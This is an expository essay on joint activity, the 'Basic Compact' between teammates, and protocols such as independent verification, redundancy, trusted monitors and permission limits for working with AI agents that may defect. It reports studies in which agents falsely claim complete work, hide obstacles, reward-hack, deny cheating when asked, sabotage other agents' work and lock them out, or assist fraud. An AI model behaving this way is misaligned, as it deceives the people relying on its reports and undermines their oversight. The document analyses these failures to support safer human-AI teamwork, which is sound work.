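# Protocols for coordinating with teammates that may defect

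## Joint activity and the agreement it rests on

Joint activity is work in which the parties intend to work together and what each does depends on what the others do. Examples include playing a duet, paying a cashier and writing a paper with a colleague. People seldom spell out the terms of such work. Each assumes that the others will help keep it coordinated, clear up misunderstandings and say so before dropping out. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines and with each other, call this agreement the Basic Compact.

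The compact takes little effort as long as everyone keeps it, but a teammate can stop keeping it without telling anyone. That possibility matters more now that companies put AI agents, which are AI models that use tools to take actions over many steps, on their teams. People who cannot count on the compact can check a teammate's results independently, give the same task to several workers, have someone they trust watch the teammate, or restrict what the teammate can do. Each of these does part of what the compact does, but with more effort, so this section starts with what the compact does.

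*Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and two colleagues, 2004), a book chapter that appeared in print in 2005, gives the standard account of joint activity. It uses a model from Herbert Clark, a psychologist of language, who had shown how much coordination two people need just to hold a conversation. Each has to follow what the other is saying while preparing a reply, and judge when to speak. But a conversation has no plan, no leader and no need for split-second timing, so Klein and colleagues also looked at relay races, highway traffic and the coaching of high school football.

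Two criteria distinguish joint activity from simultaneous activity. The parties must intend to produce something together, as the members of a relay team do, and their actions must depend on each other. Two musicians who play the same piece in different rooms are not playing a duet, and two researchers who each write half of a paper and staple the halves together have worked in parallel rather than jointly.

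Work that meets both criteria needs three things to go well. One is interpredictability, each party's ability to predict what the others will do. A driver who glances away from the road trusts the driver in front not to brake suddenly for no reason. Another is directability, each party's ability to change what the others are doing as conditions change. Waltz partners do this through shifts in pressure and posture, and a partner who misses a cue or responds too late spoils the dance.

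The third requirement, common ground, supports the other two. It is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the parties share and rely on to understand each other. A relay runner coming up behind a teammate shouts "stick," and the teammate puts a hand back for the baton. Without common ground, the runner would need a couple of sentences to convey the same thing.

Clark (1996), in *Common ground*, a chapter of the book *Using Language*, gives a stricter definition. Clark and his son are on a beach, looking at a conch shell that lies between them. The scene is what Clark calls a shared basis. A proposition p is common ground for a group if there is some basis b such that:

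1. every member has information that b holds;
2. b indicates to every member that every member has that information;
3. b indicates to every member that p.

Under this definition, people don't need to hold in mind an endless chain of "I think he thinks I think," which nobody could do. But only an all-knowing observer could say what is common ground between two people. Each of them acts on a private belief about what they share, and that belief can be wrong. Clark might think that he and his son both take the shell for a snail's, and learn of his mistake only when his son asks, "What snail shell?" One party can also cause the error deliberately. To get his son to a surprise party, Clark might say that the neighbors have a new dog to show him. The son then believes that they share a belief about a dog, while Clark knows that they do not.

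### What the parties owe each other

According to Klein and colleagues, the Basic Compact commits each party to four things. The parties align their goals to some degree, which usually means someone gives up a short-term goal for a longer-term one. They try to notice when their common ground has weakened, and they repair it. They keep their own conduct reasonably predictable. A party that intends to leave tells the others first.

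People can keep a Basic Compact without being friendly or even sharing a purpose. Those in a furious argument keep one for as long as they want the argument to go on. The parties renew the compact continually by taking their turns, acknowledging signals and showing how they have understood them. The compact can be strong or weak. International peacekeeping missions, whose members are far apart and come from different cultures, may struggle to maintain it, and some teams in that position deliberately simplify their plans because they know they could not carry out complicated ones.

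Klein and colleagues illustrate the compact with a convoy of two cars. Bob wants to drive home after a party but doesn't know the way. Alice does, and she is going somewhere near his home, so Bob can follow her. He will lose her if she speeds through traffic or runs red lights, so she should know that he is behind her and needs her help until he reaches streets he recognizes. The two should also agree on this face to face. Suppose instead that a friend tells Alice that Bob will be following, and Bob never learns whether she agreed. When she turns down a series of side streets, he may decide that she is lost and stop following her. Alice then circles back to look for him. Or Bob takes one wrong turn, and Alice concludes that he now knows the way and drives on without him.

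If they have agreed directly, Alice slows down, watches the car behind, doesn't dodge around knots of traffic and passes up a shorter route that would be harder to follow. Either of them may still leave the convoy for a good reason, but must signal to the other first.

An earlier version of the example appears in *On Acting Together* (1990), a paper on the logic of teamwork. In it, Levesque, Cohen and Nunes showed that, even between considerate drivers, it is not enough for each to intend to do his part and to know that the other intends the same. If the follower pulls over with engine trouble, the leader may take it as a sign that the follower knows the way. The follower, foreseeing this, may be afraid to pull over.

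Their remedy is a definition of joint commitment. A single agent is committed to a goal p if it believes that p is not yet true, wants p to become true, and keeps wanting this until it believes that p has come true or never can. Replacing "believes" with "mutually believe" throughout is not enough to extend this definition to a pair, because one partner may privately learn that p is impossible. That partner has to drop the goal, so the pair no longer share it. But the extended definition doesn't let the shared goal lapse until they mutually believe that p is impossible, which they do not yet.

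Levesque and colleagues therefore use a weaker condition, the "weak goal." A party has p as a weak goal if it is still pursuing p, or if it believes that p is either achieved or impossible and wants both partners to mutually believe this. Partners are jointly committed if they start out sharing the goal and each then keeps at least the weak goal until they mutually believe that p is achieved, that it is impossible, or that their reason for wanting it is gone.

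The duty to give notice follows as a theorem. A party that privately discovers that the goal is achieved or hopeless is no longer committed to pursuing it, but becomes committed to making the discovery known to the partner. So when Bob recognizes his own neighborhood, he has to flash his lights before he turns off. The proof assumes that the partners can always get the message through. It also applies only to agents that hold the joint commitment, so it doesn't cover an Alice who agrees at the door but intends to lose Bob at the first junction.

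It is less clear how loosely coordinated an activity can be and still rest on a Basic Compact. *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991), the source of Klein and colleagues' convoy example, contrasts the convoy with ordinary traffic, which it does not count as teamwork at all. Klein and colleagues agree that drivers on a highway are not a team, but they find a thin Basic Compact among them that everyone will follow the rules. Their example is a driver who turns on the emergency blinkers while rushing someone to the hospital. The driver is signaling to others that the car is no longer predictable in the usual way, which is the kind of notice the compact calls for. This broader use of the term seems more useful for mixed teams of people and machines, which often share rules and signals but not much else.

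### Four coordination costs

Coordination costs are the time and effort that go into working together instead of into the task. Klein and colleagues distinguish four kinds, and two people cooking dinner for guests will face all four.

Synchronization overhead is time lost waiting for someone else to finish, as when the cook who made the sauce has to wait for the other to boil the pasta. Communication overhead is the effort of managing a handoff. A cook who goes out for wine first has to explain what is in the oven and when it should come out. Redirection overhead is the work wasted between a change of plan and when everyone hears of it. If a guest phones to say that she is vegetarian, the cook at the stove goes on browning the beef until someone tells him. Diagnosis overhead is the extra trouble of finding out what went wrong when several people were involved. If the soup is too salty, two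 cooks have to work out whether they both added salt, while a cook working alone knows who did it.

The effort of coordinating limits how finely a team can divide its work. Four runners can share a 400-meter relay, but twenty-four would lose more time in the handoffs than they gained from having fresh runners.

Common ground reduces the effort of coordinating because people who share it can leave most things unsaid. Klein and colleagues open their chapter with two anesthesiologists in the middle of a brain operation. While the senior one was out checking on another case, the patient's heart rate fell. The resident treated the problem and paged him, but the treatment overshot and the heart began to race. The senior doctor came back, glanced at the monitors and remarked, "Nice and tachycardic," meaning too fast. The resident replied that this was better than "nice and bradycardic," meaning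 too slow. From this the senior doctor knew that the heart had first slowed, and the two could start looking for the cause without the briefing a stranger to the case would have needed.

The saving also appears in experiments. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) compares human pairs with pairs of AI agents in a reference game, where one player describes an item so that the other can pick it out. As the human pairs built up a history, they put in less effort, shortened their descriptions and settled on wordings of their own. The AI pairs also succeeded, but their effort stayed the same throughout, and their vocabulary overlapped just as much in artificial pairs with no shared history.

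Teams have to maintain their common ground, which adds to the effort of coordinating. Teams that signal less to save time make a breakdown more likely. Effective teams do much of this work before the critical period begins, when there is time for long explanations.

### Machines as parties to the compact

Klein and colleagues had automation in mind, and set out what a machine would have to do to count as a team player. A shorter version of their argument, published the same year, lists ten challenges. A machine teammate would have to take on the Basic Compact, model what its partners intend and are doing, act predictably, accept direction, make its status and intentions obvious, and read the signals others give. It would also have to negotiate goals, work with planning tools that treat every plan as tentative, help direct the team's attention to what matters, and limit the effort that coordination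 takes.

Automation at the time fell well short. In one flight simulation that Klein and colleagues cite, pilots had programmed the altitude limits for an approach when air traffic control switched the landing to a parallel runway. When they entered the new runway, the software silently deleted the limits, which still applied. A human copilot would have kept them. Of the 18 experienced pilots, four never noticed or understood what had happened, and 12 of the 14 who did notice could not recover before the aircraft broke the limits.

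Klein and colleagues concluded that no automation that existed or was on the horizon at the time could enter fully into the compact that people have with each other. They thought that, at best, some future agent might join a team as a young child does, taking words literally and missing nuance. As one example, they described an online route planner that could find the fastest or shortest route but not the least confusing one, because that depends on what the traveler already knows. This example is now dated, since a chatbot can ask the traveler what they know.

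Companies now sell AI agents as teammates. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) describes an agent that joins a team's channels in the workplace chat program Slack, where anyone in the channel can give it a task. It remembers what it has read there, follows up on quiet threads if the team allows it, and can work alone on a project for hours or days. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that the agent's internal version produced 65% of its product team's code. Todorova (2026) explains in *How Anthropic employees use Claude Tag* that the agent also decides when to join a conversation. Fortune (2026) reported that rivals offering such "virtual employees" include both startups and large companies. Nuñez (2026) reported in *Slack wants to drag AI coding out of the terminal* that by August, Slack was putting coding agents from several companies into shared channels where a whole team can watch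 and steer them.

An agent can have all of these abilities and still not know the unwritten rules of how colleagues work together. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri et al., 2026) describes a persistent, proactive agent that worked with several teams at a large technology company. Its arrival led to breakdowns over these rules, and the teams had to renegotiate whom to trust and who decides.

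Researchers still use the theory of joint activity to assess such partners. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) based a questionnaire on it, the Perceived Cooperativity Scale. Its 14 items cover, for instance, whether the partner could communicate its status and made clear what it wanted to achieve. They tested the scale in three studies with 409 participants. In one, 94 students played Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players cannot see their own cards and depend on each other's hints. On a scale from 1 to 6, the students gave human partners an average of 4.1, an agent that followed rules drawn from human play 3.7, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error) 2.4. The small gap between the human and the rule-following agent calls for some caution, because the players learned which partner was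 human before they filled in the questionnaire. The scale also measures only how cooperative a partner seemed.

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave two coding agents a feature each to add to the same software, let them exchange messages freely, then merged their code and tested whether both features worked. The two features in each of the 652 tasks were compatible by design, but they often required changes to the same lines. Agents built on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded as pairs about 25% of the time, roughly half the rate of a single agent that built both features. Messages reduced clashing edits but did not raise the success rate.

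Those models date from 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents. The kinds of failure are more informative because they closely match the parts of the theory. The agents sent vague or late messages and left direct questions unanswered, which weakened common ground. They had wrong expectations about what their partner was doing, which is a failure of interpredictability. Even when messages were clear, agents ignored agreed integration points, made claims about their code that their partner could not check, and broke explicit promises.

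## What defection is, and what coordination is left without the compact

The Basic Compact allows a party to leave a joint activity as long as it gives notice. Klein and colleagues point out that people seldom agree to work together forever and often have good reasons to stop. Leaving does harm when the others don't know about it, because they keep making plans that depend on the party that left and mistake its silence for cooperation.

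How soon the others notice a defection depends on the activity. A relay runner who has given up will not take the baton, and the whole stadium sees it. People in a conversation answer, take turns and look interested, so it usually shows when someone has stopped listening. Defection is harder to detect in highway traffic. Tailgating shows that a driver has stopped following the rules, but the only sign that a driver is following them is an uneventful trip. In football, players exchange so many signals out of view that it can be hard to know who is still coordinating with whom. Lapses are noticed fastest where one player depends closely on another, as the quarterback does on the center.

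AI agents also tend to work out of view. A developer hands over a task, turns to something else and comes back to a report. According to *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), that report often becomes the main account of what the agent did, for the developer and for any agent that later takes over the work.

### How silence passes for cooperation

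Klein and colleagues kept finding the same failure in the teams they studied, and they call it the fundamental common ground breakdown. It has four steps:

1. A believes that B has some piece of knowledge.
2. B does not have it, and doesn't realize that anyone expects him to.
3. B therefore doesn't ask for it.
4. A hears no question and concludes that B has the knowledge.

In one of their examples, Gary has given a talk in Scotland, and someone in the audience invites him to repeat it in Vienna. He can't go, so his colleague Dave agrees to give the same talk, and Gary asks his production associate, Veronica, to send Dave the presentation. Gary means everything he used in Scotland, including the handouts for an exercise, but Veronica thinks he means only the slides. She sends them, Dave confirms that he has them, and nobody has any reason to ask a question. They discover the mistake only because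 Gary drops by the day before the trip and finds Dave hurrying to prepare material that already exists.

Such an error tends to grow, because A interprets whatever B does next in light of the false belief. In a flight simulation, a crew was trying to work out whether the plane had a fuel leak or just a faulty gauge. The captain knew that a real leak would unbalance the plane, so he asked the first officer, who was flying, whether he was having any trouble. The first officer said no. The plane was handling badly, but he was keeping it level and assumed the others already knew about the leak. The crew took another ten minutes to establish that they were losing fuel.

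Klein and colleagues explain the error with Clark's "joint action ladder." A message works only if the other person notices it, takes in what it says, understands it and acts on it. Inferring down the ladder is fairly safe, since someone who acts on a message has almost certainly read it, but inferring up the ladder is risky, since someone who has received a message may not have read or understood it. People infer upward anyway, because they would get nothing done if they confirmed every step.

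A covert defector produces the same pattern on purpose. A believes that B is still keeping the compact. B is not, and knows what A believes, but says nothing, and A takes the silence as confirmation. The only difference from the innocent version is that B knows what he is withholding, but this defeats the usual remedies. One remedy is to have people report back how they have understood a request, but a defector can do this perfectly and still not do the work. Klein and colleagues doubt that it helps much even among honest teammates, since Veronica would have spelled out what she was sending only if she had already been unsure.

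Honest mismatches also tend to end in what Klein and colleagues call a coordination surprise, an event that makes no sense given what the parties believe. By then, A may have explained away several smaller oddities. A defector can anticipate these surprises and give A the explanations.

### What counts as defection

A party defects when it stops honoring the Basic Compact while the others still believe that it holds, whatever its motive. This includes a party that never meant to honor it, such as the Alice who plans from the start to lose Bob. Game theory usually defines defection more broadly, as choosing the uncooperative move whether or not anyone notices. *The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses this broader sense for AI agents that share a resource.

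Several other things can go wrong between teammates, and each calls for a different response. In the convoy they would look like this:

| Case | What happens in the convoy | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Alice takes a wrong turn and believes it is the right one | Repair: tell her, and compare what each of them knows |
| Inability | Alice can't find the way in the dark, and says so | Help |
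| Announced withdrawal | Alice signals that she is leaving, then turns off | Replanning |
| Open disagreement | Alice wants to take the highway and Bob the back roads | Negotiation |
| Conflicting instructions | Alice has promised to collect her sister first, and Bob has promised to be home by midnight | Negotiation, which may have to include the people they promised |
| Defection | Alice no longer cares whether Bob can follow, but lets him think that she is leading him | Guarding against her |

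The wrong response can do harm. If Bob guards against Alice when she has only made a mistake, he wastes effort and may offend her. If he tries to negotiate with her when she is covertly defecting, he gives her another chance to mislead him. But Bob, following in the car behind, can't tell which case he is in, because an unexpected turn could be an error, a detour to Alice's sister's house or an attempt to lose him.

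Most of these cases can also turn into defection if someone hides them. If Alice is lost she needs help, but she defects if she drives on confidently and lets Bob rely on guidance she can't give. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tests whether AI agents admit that they cannot complete a task, for example when every tool that could open the file they need is disabled. In some tasks, a download fails partway through, and the paper checks whether the agent carries on as if it had read the missing file. According to the summary in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026), agents will conceal the obstacle and report success.

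Distributed computing, the study of how separate computers work together, traditionally makes a related distinction between correct computers and faulty ones. Engineers call the most general kind of fault "Byzantine." A Byzantine machine may do anything, whether because it is broken or because someone malicious controls it. Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005), in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, found this distinction inadequate for services without a central owner, such as students in a dormitory who store backups of each other's files. Any student might save disk space by secretly not storing the files they promised to store. Protocols for Byzantine faults work only if the number of faulty machines stays below some limit, and nobody can assume a limit when every participant has a reason to cheat.

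Aiyer and colleagues therefore sort participants into three classes. Altruistic participants follow the protocol even when doing so doesn't benefit them. Rational ones are self-interested and depart from it only if they gain by doing so. Byzantine ones may depart from it for any reason. *SoK* (2019), a survey of game-theoretic models of cryptocurrency security, describes a finer division that also separates malicious participants from broken ones.

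These classes matter when choosing a response. Repairs can fix a broken participant, and the right incentives will keep a self-interested one cooperating, but neither will work on a malicious one. The classes matter less for protection, because a computer that has crashed and one that is deliberately withholding a message both leave the others waiting. A safeguard that works whatever the cause is useful when people can't tell the cause.

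Silence is also the hardest kind of misconduct to prove. If a computer signs a promise to store a file and later returns the wrong data in another signed message, Aiyer and colleagues treat the two messages as proof of misconduct. If it fails to send a message, an outsider can't tell whether the message was never sent or the report that it's missing is false. Under their protocols, a computer that doesn't get a message it expects stops serving the one that should have sent it, and can impose extra work on one that answers late. The protocols don't try to determine which computer is at fault.

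### AI agents that report work they did not do

Smyth and colleagues compared agents' final reports with records of what the agents had done. They gave 12 models five review jobs, which included auditing a billing service's code and turning a software team's backlog into a planning brief. Every job was feasible, and all the files fit within the amount of text each model can handle at once, so the agents could have read every file. The researchers counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else. Even by this lenient standard, the agents failed to cover at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs.

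The agents reported these incomplete reviews in three ways. In 152 runs they disclosed the gap, which resembles an announced withdrawal. In 213 they didn't mention it, which a user would naturally take to mean the review was complete. In the other 409, more than half, they claimed to have covered everything. The share of incomplete reviews that misled the user, by silence or by a false claim, ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

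These rates do not carry over to agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues made the jobs laborious because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior, and several of the models already have successors.

The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that had touched every file missed 32% of the defects, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58%. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed the most, 77%, but users could tell from their reports that the remaining files still needed review. The false claims were more dangerous because they gave users no reason to check again.

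Smyth and colleagues do not infer the agent's intent, and the definition of defection doesn't require them to. The user believes that the agent will say so if it stops early, but the agent stopped early and said that it had not. Still, one false statement does not show that an agent has abandoned the compact, which allows for mistakes as long as the parties try to repair them.

Yang and colleagues' cases from real coding sessions show how blurred the line can be. One agent added four to-do files to the six already there and announced that the total had gone from 6 to 14. When the user asked how, the agent counted again and corrected the number, as a good teammate would. Another merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done," but it had uploaded to the wrong place, so the change the user was waiting for had not arrived.

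Of 435 reports that Yang and colleagues sampled, 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. They also examined 339 such claims that agents had admitted to when users challenged them, and found that 69% overstated the success of the work. This imbalance could reflect dishonesty, since honest mistakes should sometimes understate success, but it could also arise because users have little reason to challenge an agent that undersells its work. Whatever the cause, handling a disputed claim took on average 4.3 further messages from the user and almost 13 minutes of the agent's time.

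Other conduct is harder to explain innocently. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) presents case studies in which frontier models acting as agents sabotaged code and assisted fraud.

### How often agents cheat

Gray Swan (2026), a company that tests the safety of AI models, launched a public Frontier Hazard Tracker on December 1. One of its tests covers reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in how its work is scored instead of doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs across 25 scenarios, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%.

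Someone who works with an agent from the bottom of that list can expect it to cheat them regularly. The risk is much smaller with an agent from the top, but it grows with the number of opportunities to cheat. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's argument that agents have many such opportunities a day, so the rate should be very close to zero. If an agent has an independent 0.8% chance of cheating at each opportunity, the probability that it cheats at least once in 100 opportunities is 1 − 0.992<sup>100</sup>, or about 55%. At 4.1%, the probability is more than 98%.

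The rates also depend on the test. In October 2026 the nonprofit Center for AI Safety introduced a similar measure called CheatBench. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cheated least, at 11%, well above the 4.1% that Gray Swan measured, and that the next-best model cheated 39% of the time. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, said that a plain instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes limit the cheating. An agent that stops cheating when told to may not have known the rules, which would make some of this cheating a failure of common ground rather than defection. An agent that takes a shortcut and says so has not defected, because it leaves nobody with a false belief.

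### When conflicting instructions look like sabotage

Agents can also suspect defection where there was none. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of the same model were each told to convert a Python program on a shared machine into a different language from the others. At first, none knew that the others existed. Each episode lasted four hours, and the researchers ran 120 episodes with each model.

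With every model, agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage the others' work and protect their own. An episode could end by force, when one agent shut the others out; by passivity, when all but one gave up; or by truce, when all agreed on a way out. Most episodes with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or were still unresolved when time ran out, which happened in dozens of episodes. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, although in some, one agent first shut the others out and then reversed this.

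None of these agents had defected at the start. They had no compact with each other, and each was faithfully following its instructions. They did interfere with each other, but they were wrong to conclude that the others were hostile. Once they acted on that conclusion, covert sabotage followed, which made it partly true.

The agents that reached a truce recognized that the others had conflicting instructions. Many then apologized, removed the obstacles they had set for each other and asked for a human to step in. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to compare how well the versions in each language performed, and the losers gave up their assignments. The rate of truces may have been high partly because all three agents were copies of one model, which could make it easier for each to guess how the others would reason.

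### Why confidence has to come from elsewhere

Suppose that a teammate might be defecting and nobody can tell by looking. The case for using protocols in place of the compact then has three steps:

1. Joint activity requires each party to be reasonably confident that the others will do their part.
2. If a teammate may be defecting covertly, its own signals cannot supply that confidence.
3. The confidence must therefore come from something the teammate does not control, or the activity must shrink until it needs less of it.

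Klein and colleagues make reasonable confidence a condition of the compact. How much is reasonable depends on the work. A relay runner who sprints off before the baton arrives needs a lot of confidence in the runner behind, while a tourist who asks a stranger for directions to a café needs very little, because a wrong answer wastes only a few minutes. Much more confidence is needed where one party can ruin the result for everyone. In Kulshreshtha and colleagues' simulation, agents that all cooperated sustained their shared resource for the full 12 rounds, but a single kind of uncooperative behavior could collapse the system within one to seven rounds. AI-based defenses caught some of these behaviors, but others remained largely undetectable.

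The claim about signals follows from how evidence works. A signal supports the belief that a teammate is cooperating only to the extent that cooperators send it more often than defectors do:

odds of cooperation after the signal = odds before × P(signal | cooperating) / P(signal | defecting)

If a defector can say "done" as easily as anyone else, the fraction on the right is 1, and the listener has learned nothing.

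Real agents are not such perfect deceivers, and Smyth and colleagues' counts suggest how far their reports can be trusted. The agents touched every file in 366 runs and falsely claimed to have done so in 409. Even if the agents claimed completeness in all 366 complete reviews, that claim would be true in only 366 of 775 cases, or 47%. A user who knew only the overall rate would put the chance of a complete review at 32%. The claim therefore carried some information, but it was still more likely to be false than true. It was informative only because some agents with incomplete reviews admitted the gap or said nothing about it, whereas a deliberate defector would claim the review was complete.

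A teammate can't reliably find out whether an agent defected by asking it. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat in its cybersecurity tests. When researchers asked about the cheating, the models did not reliably admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. The reasoning they wrote while working often omitted it too. AISI does not infer an intent to deceive, since some of the models may have misunderstood what was allowed, but a teammate who has only the agent's word faces the same problem either way.

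More conversation may not help either. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* that an AI agent's fluent writing is a weak sign that it has evidence for what it writes. They also suggest that repeated updates, which normally bring teammates' understanding closer together, may drive it further apart. They offer this as a problem for future research and have not tested it, but it fits covert defection, in which every additional report can reinforce a false picture.

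Some signals are hard for a defector to fake. A contractor can put down a deposit, and a programmer can deliver code that anyone can run. The confidence then comes from holding the deposit or running the code, and the teammate's assurances add nothing. Signed messages can prove that a computer misbehaved if it contradicts itself, as in Aiyer and colleagues' backup system, but they can't show that a computer with no contradictions so far is trustworthy.

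The remaining step can be challenged, because people have other reasons for trusting each other, the most natural being a good track record. But a record covers only the results that somebody checked, and it predicts future conduct only if the teammate stays the same. Lou and colleagues point out that an agent's behavior can shift when its developer updates the model, its instructions or its access to tools, sometimes without the user knowing. Incentives are another possible reason for trust, but they work only on a teammate that responds to them, and somebody else has to enforce them. Track records and incentives therefore both rely on something outside the teammate's control, as the argument predicts.

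A person can also accept the risk. Someone who asks an agent to draft a birthday invitation needs no protocol. The argument for adopting one applies only to work where a hidden failure would matter.

Outside evidence helps an agent only if the agent uses it. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a situation it could observe only through reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report, which gave every agent the means to identify the liar, but nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable. As the rate of lying rose, agents based on Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while those based on Sonnet models fell to 62%.

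### Whether this is still joint activity

One could object that a person who checks a teammate's every result and restricts its every action is no longer working with it. Cohen and Levesque would partly agree, since they don't count ordinary traffic as teamwork even though the drivers coordinate. The objection is correct about a teammate that really has defected, because joint activity requires both parties to intend it. If Alice plans from the start to lose Bob, they are not driving in a convoy, though Bob believes they are, and no protocol can change that.

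But Bob doesn't know which Alice he is following. If she is honest, they both intend the trip and adjust to each other, even though Bob takes precautions. The compact also comes in degrees. Drivers on a highway have never met and nobody directs them, yet they coordinate at speeds where a mistake can kill. They rely on turn signals, brake lights and rules that the police enforce on unwilling drivers, so they don't have to judge the character of everyone on the road.

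The thinner compact supports less joint activity. Strangers in traffic don't attempt anything as delicate as passing a baton, and they can't rely on the kind of shorthand that let two anesthesiologists exchange a diagnosis in a few words. How much joint activity remains possible depends on how much of the work still lets the parties respond to each other, and for some tasks very little may remain.

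### A convoy with an Alice who may mislead

Bob still wants to get home from the party, and Alice still knows the way, but this time he has some reason to think she may mislead him. He would rather follow her than find his own way in the dark, because she is probably honest. So before they leave, he gets his own map and marks a bridge, a gas station and a church that he should pass, with a rough time for each.

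He then follows Alice as before, and at each of these checkpoints he compares where he is with where he should be. If the bridge doesn't appear when it should, he stops following her and goes back to the last place he recognized. He has also made sure that he has enough fuel and a charged phone, so he can leave the convoy at any point without being stranded. A dishonest Alice can therefore waste only the time since the last checkpoint and the time it takes him to get back. More checkpoints would reduce the possible loss, but he would spend more time looking at the map.

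These precautions don't tell Bob why something has gone wrong. Alice may skip the bridge because she has heard that it is closed, and from his car that looks the same as betrayal. He can call and ask, but he can't rely on her answer if he doubts her. He needs a rule he can follow without knowing her reasons, so he will sometimes abandon an honest Alice who had found a better road.

The map and checkpoints are a form of independent verification, which means checking a result with evidence that does not pass through the party that claims it. Bob could instead rely on redundancy, by asking several other guests separately for the route and comparing their answers (replication) or by asking Alice to describe it again and comparing her two versions (resampling). He could bring a friend of his who knows the area to watch where Alice is going, as a trusted monitor. Or he could restrict Alice's permissions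 by deciding in advance which roads he will follow her on, so that she needs his agreement to take him onto any other.

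## Independent verification of claimed work

Bob's map gives him independent verification because Alice did not draw it. If she had sketched the route for him before they left, comparing the sketch with the road would show only whether she was following the route she had drawn.

Whether verification is independent depends on where the evidence comes from, not on how many people review it. Suppose an agent reports that it has repaired an online shop's checkout page and that all the tests pass. A manager who reads and approves the report has verified nothing, and neither has a second manager who does the same. A programmer who runs the tests has verified that they pass, as long as the agent could not alter the tests or their output. If the agent wrote the tests, the evidence is only partly independent, because the agent chose what to test.

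### Signals that resemble verification

An acknowledgment shows only that a message has arrived. Dave truthfully confirmed that he had Gary's slides, but the handouts were still missing. Similarly, an agent's reply that it will read every file shows that it received the request, not that it has read the files.

A party's report on its own work can be accurate in every detail and still leave out what the reader most needs to know. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of the safety documentation for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models, quotes OpenAI's finding that these models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. Specific reports are still useful because they give a checker something to test. A checker can quickly confirm "I uploaded the change to this address" but has to guess what to look at if the report is just "Done".

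Checking that someone followed a procedure shows that certain steps took place, but not that the work is correct. Many hospitals require two nurses to verify certain medicines before a patient receives them. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a research review, warns that a documented check may not be independent, since the second nurse may only be confirming what the first one says. In the children's units that *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* describes, two nurses had to sign for each medicine, but the check behind the signatures was "performative at best." One nurse saw no reason to repeat the whole process for a dose that had not changed in three shifts. Signatures are still useful, because a missing one is a good sign that nobody checked.

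### How much a check costs

Whether verification is practical depends largely on how much effort it takes compared with the work itself. Some tasks are far easier to check than to do. Finding the two prime numbers that multiply to a very large number can take an enormous amount of computing, but a computer can multiply them in an instant to check the answer. Mathematical proofs are also easy to check if they are written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. People can then know that a proof is valid without trusting whoever wrote it or following the reasoning. They still have to confirm that the statement it proves is the one they meant, but the statement is much shorter than the proof.

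People can also check work that ends in a measurable score, even if they are less skilled at it than the agent. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) argues that people can delegate such tasks even to AIs they don't trust, because anyone can measure how well the AI did. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research and measured how much computing power their experiments needed to reach a given score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much as the best human expert, though the margin of error was wide. A reader who could not have designed any of the experiments could still understand the score.

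For other tasks, the only way to check an answer is to do the work again. *Incentivizing Outsourced Computation* (Belenkiy, Chase and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of simulating how a protein folds, where checking the result means running the simulation again.

The work needed to verify a review can also depend on what the agent reports. When an agent reviews a large program, a programmer can check a reported defect by looking at that line, but has to read the whole program to confirm a report of no defects. This is one reason why the false claims of complete reviews that Smyth and colleagues counted are so awkward for users. A user could plant a few defects in advance, as those researchers did, and see whether the agent finds them. This takes much less work than repeating the review, but it measures how carefully the agent read and does not reveal the defects that were already there.

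### Work that rests on judgment

Some work has no answer that a checker could compute, even with unlimited time. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals is better. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals and recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field to score them from 1 to 5. The researchers scored the proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

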